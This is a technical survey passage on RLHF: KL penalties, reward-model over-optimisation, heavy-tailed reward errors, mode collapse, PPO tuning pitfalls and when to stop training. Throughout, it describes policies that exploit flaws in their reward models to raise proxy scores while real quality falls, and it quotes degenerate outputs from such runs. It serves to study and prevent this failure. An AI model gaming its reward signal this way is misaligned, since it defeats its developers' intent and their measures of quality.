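Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 70 to 1 for A over C. At β = 1, C's five-point reward lead is evidence of about 148 to 1 for C, so the posterior favours C by about 2 to 1.

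On this view, the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model. Training on reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that better exploration would not prevent it, because putting any probability on even the second-best answer lowers the expected reward. Collapse is a problem because users may want variety, and because a model that spreads its probability over several answers gives some indication of its uncertainty.

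In the Bayesian reading, a run can fail in two ways. The target π* may be bad because the reward model or β is wrong, or training may not get close to the target. A better optimiser helps only with the second problem, and if the target is bad, it moves the policy there sooner.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account takes the reward model as given and offers little help in choosing settings. It also did not explain why Anthropic's researchers had found that proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of KL during training. A square-root relationship does follow if the scores of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy for a given β then gains σ²/β in proxy reward at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL). But this relationship holds across finished runs with different penalties, whereas Anthropic's finding was about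 the course of a run.

The analogy with Bayesian inference has a weakness that matters more for over-optimisation. Someone reasoning by Bayes' rule would give less weight to reward scores known to be unreliable for a given kind of answer, but the penalised objective uses the same β for every answer, even one unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### What the penalty did in early experiments

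Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 using PPO with a KL penalty to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the story task, they also relied on it to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because annotators judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy.

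Samples from a policy trained without the penalty show how much the story task depended on it. The reward in this test was an Amazon review classifier's score for how positive the text sounded. Given a passage about a woman's love for a man, the policy continued: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A second sample for the same passage was identical.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which simply rewards varied output. The text varied slightly more but was still gibberish. An identity set out in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain this:

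−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, so the KL penalty contains an entropy bonus. The other term rewards text to which the reference policy assigns high probability, which keeps the language fluent.

A policy that stays close to natural language can still produce terrible text. In Ziegler and colleagues' system, a coding error once reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy close to natural language. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write only those, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

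The same β could lead to quite different KL divergences in runs that differed only in their random seed. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target KL and let the software adjust β after each update:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips it to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. That is the most β can change in one update, so doubling it takes 35 updates in a row. The controller makes runs comparable, but someone still has to choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

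For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These settings are loose because the reward was scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's answers. At the optimum, a one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and by about 300 trillion when β = 0.03. Training may end before the policy reaches that optimum. In the Amazon-review task, where the researchers could estimate the optimum, PPO was still well short of it after two million continuations. How far the policy moves therefore depends on both the penalty and the length of training, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen KL.

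### Rare but enormous errors

The KL penalty depends on how often a policy produces an unusual answer, regardless of the size of that answer's reward. If the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors, a policy can exploit them so rarely that the KL barely increases and still get a large average reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove their result on heavy-tailed errors this way. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. If the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward M and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

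To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, and scale down all other answers evenly. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of answers now score at least t. The cost in KL is approximately

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

and this shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose that the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and that c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of these answers from one in a billion to 1%, at a cost of about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the cost is about 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would cost 50 nats.

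If gold reward has a light tail, it barely moves in this construction, because its average can't differ much between two policies when the KL divergence between them is small. Almost all of the gain in proxy reward is therefore error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a target KL would not help either, because a policy held at a fixed KL can keep raising its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and its gold reward would probably end up no better than the original model's.

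Reward models do not seem to have heavy tails so far. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of ordinary samples were consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score as highly as possible. The best one they found was so improbable under their reference chat model that writing it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every sequence, and future reward sources may behave differently. Developers can also remove the problem by capping the reward, unless the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits.

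PPO would also have to find the exploit. It learns from answers that the policy generates, and a run of two million answers is unlikely to include a one-in-a-billion exploit unless training on milder versions first makes it more likely. The theorem shows that bad policies exist within a small KL divergence, but it doesn't show that training reaches them.

Optimising the proxy does improve the answers when its errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But this is an odd defence of the KL penalty, because in that case there is nothing to restrain and a looser penalty always gives better answers.

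The penalty is most useful between these extremes, when errors are moderate in size and concentrated in kinds of answer that the reference policy seldom writes, like C in the example. The observed over-optimisation suggests that this case is common. Kwa and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation to errors that depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

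### A penalty that grows faster

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for single answers is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1

with the average again taken over the policy's answers. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. When a policy raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. Starting from 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000 and the logarithm only 8.5. The χ² penalty is therefore far harsher on answers that the reference policy almost never writes.

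They also prove a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward on the same answers. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/c) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²) )

In the three-answer example, c is about 0.65, so the proxy seems fairly good on ordinary answers. For the policy at β = 5, the bound guarantees a gold gain of 0.027 in the original units, and the true gain is 0.038. At β = 1, the bound is slightly below zero, so it doesn't guarantee a gain, and gold reward falls by 0.025. Calculating the bound requires gold judgements only for the reference policy's answers, and a developer could collect these judgements before training starts.

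In experiments on chat-style RLHF, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard and picked the best coefficient for each penalty. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. KL was enough to prevent the large drop in reward seen with no penalty, though χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients.

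The other half of their proposal, which matters more for agents, is to compare policies by their occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, a seemingly small change in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Neither a KL nor a χ² penalty on differences between action distributions improved on the original policy in this simulator. Penalising differences in occupancy cut the loss in true reward by about a third.

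The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a model writes a single answer, but they differ when it holds long conversations or uses tools, because small changes in its choices can then lead to very different situations. The KL penalty's success in single-turn chat is therefore weak evidence that it will restrain an agent.

### Collapse onto a few answers

Korbak and colleagues praise the penalty for preserving variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that, at common settings, the penalised objective itself asks for a policy with little variety. Their argument starts from the odds between two answers at the optimum:

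log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

If the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as likely. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the original odds remain at every value of β, so a solution that was 15 times rarer than the other stays 15 times rarer.

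By the same formula, a small β can turn a narrow majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the policy. Suppose that 55% of people prefer one view and 45% the opposite one. A reward model that fits these choices scores the majority view 0.20 higher. If the reference policy is evenly split, the optimal policy at β = 1 reproduces the 55–45 split, but at β = 0.05 it expresses the majority view 98% of the time.

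In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. With the number of training steps fixed, a weaker KL penalty made the models worse at adopting the opposite view when a prompt explicitly asked for it. This supports the criticism of loose penalties and shows that a tighter one preserves a useful ability. Later studies of how much variety RLHF removes in practice point to the same trade-off.

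*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues formally that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does. This is correct if collapse means that answers disappear completely. But the guarantee has little practical value if an answer's remaining probability is one in 10^43, because the answer would almost never be sampled.

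*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the limits of the network. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy at a very small β would write only correct answers while keeping the reference policy's variety among them. If the network cannot represent that policy, training favours the most accurate one it can represent, because even a slight advantage in accuracy, multiplied by 1/β, outweighs any loss of variety.

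A tempting fix is to swap the two policies inside the divergence and penalise KL(π_ref ‖ π), known as forward KL, which charges heavily for abandoning answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that this version produced several styles of solution where the usual one produced a single style. GX-Chen and colleagues are more sceptical. They show that the optimum becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

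where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This can also concentrate on a few answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise argues that forward KL, reverse KL and a symmetrical alternative all fail when reward gaps are large relative to β.

The three-answer example supports both positions. At β = 0.1, forward KL preserves more variety, leaving A with a probability of 1.4%, compared with about 10^−20 under the usual penalty. But forward KL can also make over-optimisation worse. At β = 1, it gives the exploit, C, a probability of 79%, compared with 50% under the usual penalty.

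GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy has a similar risk. They set a reward threshold for good answers, then increase the rewards of the rarer answers that pass it until all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments, this improved both quality and variety. The method suits verifiable rewards, where a high score means the answer is correct. With an imperfect reward model, C also counts as good. In the example, a threshold of 1 would raise C's share at β = 5 from 2.5% to 25%.

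### Restraint without repair

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that staying near a reference policy does not correct the faulty reward. The policy still optimises the same proxy, but less strongly, and it gives up real improvements along with false ones. The modest gain for B at β = 5 is an example.

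One method treats the reward model's scores as uncertain within an error budget. Training then looks for a policy with low regret under any scores within that budget, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best one for those scores. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward. In the paper's tests, the method's gold reward peaked at 1.43 during training, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more familiar robust method, which guards against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest regret, peaked at 0.79.

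These results suggest that correcting the reward signal can achieve more than restraint alone. But unlike the penalty, the method ignores how likely each answer was under the reference policy. So if the error budget in the three-answer example is 5, just enough to cover the mistake about C, the exact solution gives C 90% and B 10%, even though the reference policy rarely wrote C. A larger budget only moves the solution towards an even split. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also still uses KL to measure drift and decide how large the budget should be.

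Distance from the reference policy is a crude guide to where the reward model is wrong, but it requires no further labels and no theory of the errors. Its main limitation is that software measures it only on the training prompts, so a policy can stay close to the reference there and change elsewhere. Lambert notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT project mixed ordinary pretraining text into PPO training to repair losses on public language benchmarks. But he also cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL on the new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. Drift on the training prompts can therefore indicate damage elsewhere, even though penalizing that drift does not directly prevent the damage.

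## Why PPO is hard to tune on language models

PPO can make a language model worse even when the reward is correct. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* describes training a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Before PPO, the supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. After a basic PPO run with a batch size of 64, it solved only 18.0%. Errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the drop, because the run did not use one.

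Three changes, added one after another, turned the loss into a gain:

| Training | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

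For the dialogue column, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on human preferences and scored it with a reward model not used in training. Basic PPO already achieved nearly all of the gain in dialogue, so a set-up that works in chat can fail badly on code.

The last change slowly moves the reference policy toward the trained one, so the KL penalty mostly limits recent changes to the policy. This suits a task with reliable tests, but with a learned reward model it would also weaken the protection against drifting into unfamiliar answers.

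### Noisy updates and bad forecasts

Batch size matters because PPO has to estimate, from a sample of answers, which change to the weights would raise the reward. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate how closely the estimated direction matches the true one:

alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

An alignment of 1 means the direction is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the true one. B is the number of answers in the batch, ν measures how noisy the individual answers are, and c is the alignment that an unlimited batch would reach. For example, if ν = 1,000 and c = 0.9, a batch of 64 gives an alignment of 0.22, a batch of 512 gives 0.52 and a batch of 4,096 gives 0.81. Errors in the value network can lower c, and a larger batch does not raise it.

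Normalising the advantages means subtracting their average over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the value network's predictions are too low, and four tokens have advantages of 4, 5, 5 and 6. PPO would push up the probability of all four, including the worst. After normalisation the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so PPO pushes the worst token's probability down and the best token's up. Normalisation also keeps the size of the advantages steady as the rewards change during a run.

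The value network's forecasts are often far too low at the start of training, because developers usually copy the network from the reward model, which learned to score only finished answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows a reward model's output at each token of one summary. The output is mostly between −4 and −7, then climbs steeply over the last few tokens to a final score of 0.65. A value network copied from this model would initially forecast about −5 partway through a summary that will score 0.65.

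Generalised advantage estimation then spreads that five-point jump backwards. With λ = 0.95, a token ten places before the jump gets about 3 points of credit, and one forty places before it about 0.6. This credit is unrelated to how good the tokens are. Normalisation removes the average but leaves later tokens with more credit than earlier ones. Training gradually corrects the forecasts, but the policy changes in the meantime.

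One fix is to freeze the policy and train the value network until its predictions are accurate. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found that this made training more stable. They also found that starting the value network from the supervised model instead of the reward model led to similar final results, so the choice seems to matter mainly in the early updates. Huang and colleagues still recommend starting from the reward model, arguing that it gives better initial gradients than an untrained network.

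When the policy and value networks share weights, updates to the value network early in training can partly destroy the policy's language ability. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by giving the value network its own weights.

### Reward scale, dropout and unfinished answers

Reward models trained in the same way can give scores on quite different scales. In Huang and colleagues' project, the average score on the validation comparisons was 0.9 for reward models with 2.8 billion parameters and 4.8 for those with 6.9 billion. They therefore shifted each model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

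Some implementations also divide the scores by their standard deviation. This keeps the updates similar in size, but it can change the strength of the KL penalty. The optimal policy depends on r/β, so halving the scores before subtracting the penalty has the same effect as doubling β. The same value of β may therefore give a much stricter or looser penalty in one project than in another.

Normalisation can have side effects that look like a change in quality. When Huang and colleagues rescaled the rewards within each batch, the summaries became shorter and the judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the models with and without rescaling did about equally well.

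Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, also makes PPO harder to tune. It switches off a random part of the network on each pass, so the same weights can give the same token different probabilities. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the answer. Before the first update the ratio should be exactly 1, but with dropout the second pass might give 0.13, making the ratio 1.3. With ε = 0.2, the clip then removes the gradient for a good token as if the policy had already moved too far. Dropout adds the same noise to the KL penalty. Turning dropout off fixes both problems, and Huang and colleagues did so in all three stages of training.

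The reward model can't meaningfully score an answer that lacks an end marker, the special token that closes a text. Its training loss depends only on its output at that marker, so its outputs at other tokens are meaningless as scores. The usual remedy is to give unfinished answers a fixed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to texts that lacked a full stop or line break in the right place, and Huang and colleagues describe the same score for a missing end marker.

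Giving unfinished answers a score of −1 discourages them only if finished answers usually score higher. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to two sample summaries from their smallest supervised model. If finished answers scored this low, a −1 for unfinished ones would reward the model for failing to stop.

A more obscure mistake can prevent a model from learning to stop at all. Software pads short texts with a special token so that every text in a batch has the same length, and it leaves that token out of the loss. Many projects use the end marker as the padding token. The software then leaves the real end markers out of the loss too, so supervised fine-tuning never teaches the model to stop. Nothing crashes, and the only symptom may be that answers run on too long.

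### An open reproduction and its two failed runs

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of this kind, some of which they inferred from OpenAI's released code and models. They wanted to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project with open models. They ran the whole pipeline on Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds at each size. OpenAI had searched for good learning rates at several stages, but Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout. In each PPO run, the policy generated a million summaries, going through about 117,000 posts between eight and nine times.

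The recipe mostly worked. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The models at the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. PPO also beat supervised training at every summary length, so its advantage did not come only from writing longer summaries.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. They ended about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' final policies, trained with the same β of 0.05, were at 14 and 18 nats. GPT-3.5 preferred the failed runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One failed run produced a summary that began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued without spaces.

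The failure in these two runs was over-optimisation, not unstable training. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 2.5 points of reward at 50 nats and 4.25 points at 85 nats. The reward after subtracting the penalty was still higher in these runs, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than the penalty. Unstable training would have made the reward stall or collapse, but PPO increased the quantity it had to maximise while the summaries got worse.

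The smallest reward models agreed with human labels on 63% of comparisons but with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40%, which is worse than chance. GPT-3.5 may therefore have judged all the 1-billion-parameter policies too harshly, although summaries without spaces are bad by any reasonable standard.

The failure also depended on the seed, since the other 1-billion-parameter runs used the same settings without drifting as far. A β that is safe for one seed may therefore be unsafe for another, which fits Ziegler and colleagues' observation that the same β can lead to different KL divergences. Each seed also produced its own reward model, so the experiment can't show whether the difference came from chance in PPO or chance in the reward model.

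### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, saw a similar failure when training 7-billion-parameter chat models. With ordinary PPO, the training loss converged and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not show matching improvements. The policy produced a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored unusually highly, which they call pattern collapse. They discuss it as an instability of PPO but also describe the policy as over-optimised, and the second description fits the evidence better.

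Zheng and colleagues found three measurements more informative than the reward curve: KL divergence, answer length and perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own next token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t) )

If the policy gives every token it writes a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probabilities rise to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2. A collapsed policy has low perplexity because it assigns high probability to its stock phrases. Its answers are also longer, and its KL divergence is high.

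Measurements such as response length and perplexity do not depend on the reward model, but they show only that the policy has changed, not whether the change is bad. Both moved in much the same way early in all of Zheng and colleagues' runs, including those that stayed stable. A useful policy may also need to give longer answers than the supervised model did.

They then tested common PPO techniques one at a time. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range, such as −0.3 to 0.3, kept training stable for a while, but KL and length continued to climb, so training would probably have collapsed later. Looser clipping raised rewards but not human ratings. A bonus for varied output worked only with carefully chosen settings.

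The KL penalty was the most reliable remedy. Anthropic's researchers had earlier used a coefficient of 0.001 and noticed little effect, but Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for long runs. Some of their policies gave much better answers with a KL divergence of almost zero, so a large improvement does not always require much drift.

The final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with normalised and clipped rewards, a pretrained value network and limits on gradient size. It also reuses only recently generated answers and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. Training with it ran for 10,000 steps without a collapse. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the supervised model in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

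PPO-max made training stable, but Zheng and colleagues warn that stability does not guarantee better results. They focused more on stability than on final performance, and worked mostly with a single model size. Even in stable runs, scores on a Chinese exam benchmark fell after PPO, though mixing in pretraining text recovered part of the drop.

### The cost of finding out

Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning run for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs. Newer hardware is faster, but PPO still needs more compute and memory than other kinds of training because it has to generate fresh answers throughout the run and uses four networks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that if the networks are all the same size, the memory requirement approaches four times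 the policy's parameter count. Models with more than 7 billion parameters often have to be split across several GPUs.

Testing seven learning rates with four seeds each would take almost 25 GPU-years at 320 GPU-days per PPO run. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for their supervised and reward models, but chose the PPO learning rates using "small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. A published PPO setting may simply be one that worked, with no evidence that nearby settings would have been worse.

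Too few runs also make it hard to tell an improvement from luck. In Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit experiments, a policy trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. They suspected noise, and noted that repeating runs with human labellers is expensive. They said the apparent benefit of collecting labels during training, rather than all beforehand, might also be largely noise on news articles.

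Software errors are hard to catch for similar reasons. The sign-flip bug described earlier led Ziegler and colleagues' model to write sexually explicit text. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. Labellers were reading the model's output during training, so one of them could have stopped the run hours before the researchers woke up.

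### Whether tuning pays off

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, the source of the programming example, also gives evidence that PPO is worth tuning. It compared tuned PPO with DPO, which skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. On a standard set of dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On safety prompts, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's answers also scored higher for helpfulness under a separate reward model.

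The gap between PPO and DPO was larger in programming. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, PPO raised the solve rate from 15.2% to 22.4%. A version of DPO that repeatedly generated and labelled new programs reached 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none of the problems.

The study also gives a theoretical reason for DPO's difficulties. Suppose the data contains only one comparison, in which answer A beats answer B, and the reference policy never writes a third answer, C. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is minimized whenever B has zero probability, even if C has a probability of 0.9. PPO with a KL penalty can't learn that policy, because the penalty for writing C would be infinite.

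This evidence shows that poor tuning may explain PPO's poor results on academic benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that PPO is better in general, because a DPO model that writes no correct programs may itself be badly tuned, and PPO did not do best in every test. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, the PPO model solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, and the supervised model solved 30.0%.

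By 2026, parts of the recipe had become standard, but PPO still needed adjusting for each task. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned value networks after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, on the grounds that the networks used extra memory, complicated training and made unreliable predictions, though some developers have since returned to them. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to find out when a value network helps.

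Wei and colleagues' version of PPO uses a pretrained value network and normalised advantages, much like the earlier recipes, but it sets λ according to the length of the answer because the old default of 0.95 scales badly with length. At the first token of a 48-token summary, λ = 0.95 gives the final score a weight of about 9% and leaves the rest to the value network's intermediate forecasts. For a 4,096-token solution, that weight falls to about 10^−91, so the advantage effectively depends only on the forecasts. The length-based setting that discounts the final score least keeps its weight at about one half or more for answers of any length.

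They also replaced PPO's clip with a rule that ignores any token whose probability ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. The ratio can differ from 1 even before an update if separate software generates the answers. This is a newer form of the dropout problem.

PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. On mathematics problems, GRPO matched PPO at batches of about 250 to 1,000 answers, and outperformed the version of PPO that relied most on its value network. For agents working in a computer terminal, in sessions of up to 65,536 tokens, GRPO needed batches of about 2,000 to match PPO. Once the two methods performed equally well, GRPO used less computing power. The terminal comparison used only one training seed per setting, so the crossover point there is uncertain.

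Other settings remain just as hard to predict. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on a number puzzle and found that performance neither rose nor fell steadily as the KL coefficient increased. If moving the coefficient in one direction helps, moving it further in that direction may not.

These newer results come from tasks with verifiable rewards, and Wei and colleagues also gave their value network for mathematics the correct answer and a worked solution. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so its value networks cannot be given this information. The newer recipes make PPO easier to run on tasks that can be checked automatically, but they provide little evidence about how it behaves with a learned reward model.

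## How to decide when to stop a training run

The aim of early stopping is to keep the checkpoint with the highest gold reward. Developers can't observe gold reward directly during a run, so they have to use other measurements to infer when it has peaked.

The argument for early stopping has four premises:

1. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for the quality of answers.
2. Gold reward peaks while proxy reward is still rising.
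3. The proxy reward on the training chart does not reveal the peak.
4. A KL penalty does not by itself bring the run to rest at the peak.

### Testing the premises

Reward models become less accurate as the answers improve. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested one reward model on answers from three sources in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons between answers from their early models, 70% between answers picked by best-of-n sampling, and 67% between answers written by RLHF policies. Good answers are harder to rank, which may explain part of the drop. But the team's reward models also made plain mistakes, such as strongly preferring an answer claiming that the United States has 270 presidential electors (it has 538) to an admission of ignorance.

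Gold reward peaks early and then declines in some runs but not in others. Stiennon and colleagues saw the decline with human judges, and Gao and colleagues saw it with a gold reward model. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested for it in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and optimised the proxy progressively harder. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. In the rest, the most heavily optimised policy was also the best one. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards and is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline.

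Some language-model runs stop improving. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, describes PPO runs of 150 to 200 steps and reports that training for up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement in either the reward or a simulated measure of human preference. Stopping such a run saves computing time but does not prevent over-optimisation.

The training chart hides the peak because proxy reward behaves so regularly. Bai and colleagues found that it rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against √KL. They explain this with a small-change approximation. Suppose training changes the probability of each answer y by s × v(y), where s is the size of the change and the values v(y) sum to zero. Then

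change in average reward = s Σ_y v(y) r(y)

KL ≈ (s²/2) Σ_y v(y)² / π_ref(y)

Doubling s doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL, so the gain is proportional to √KL. The KL has no term proportional to s because the changes in probability sum to zero, while the reward has one because the initial policy was not optimal for it.

This calculation doesn't use gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy reward also seemed to eventually grow roughly linearly with √KL, even at distances where gold reward was falling. A developer who tracked only proxy reward against √KL would see no reason to stop.

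### The KL penalty as a kind of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several penalty coefficients. KL kept growing without a penalty and levelled off with a strong one. When they plotted gold reward against the policy's KL, the curves for all the coefficients overlapped. The penalty therefore gave no more gold reward than training without one and stopping at the same KL would have.

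This supports the premise that a KL penalty does not by itself stop a run at the peak. If β is too small, the run passes the peak, and if β is too large, the run settles before reaching it. A penalty may also have little effect. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and their policies usually stayed below a KL divergence of 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

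Searching for the peak also takes less compute with early stopping. One run without a penalty passes through a range of KL values and can save a checkpoint at each, whereas trying another penalty coefficient β takes another run. But a run with a well-chosen penalty can settle near the peak and stay there without monitoring.

At the same KL, policies trained with the penalty scored higher with the proxy reward model but no better with the gold model. A developer who compared the runs by proxy reward would wrongly prefer the penalised one.

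In an online discussion of the experiment, one reader pointed out that the two methods must have produced different policies, because the proxy scored them differently, and that the gold model just happened to score them the same. The reader added that the gold scores should also differ if the reward model were very accurate, because a higher proxy reward would then mean better answers. One guess in reply was that penalised runs may exploit the reward model more because they take many more steps to reach a given KL. In that case, a better reward model might remove the difference in proxy reward instead of turning it into a real gain. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much the policies differed.

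Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They saw some evidence that other settings behave differently, although the pattern also appeared in other environments. PPO's clip indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

### What each signal misses

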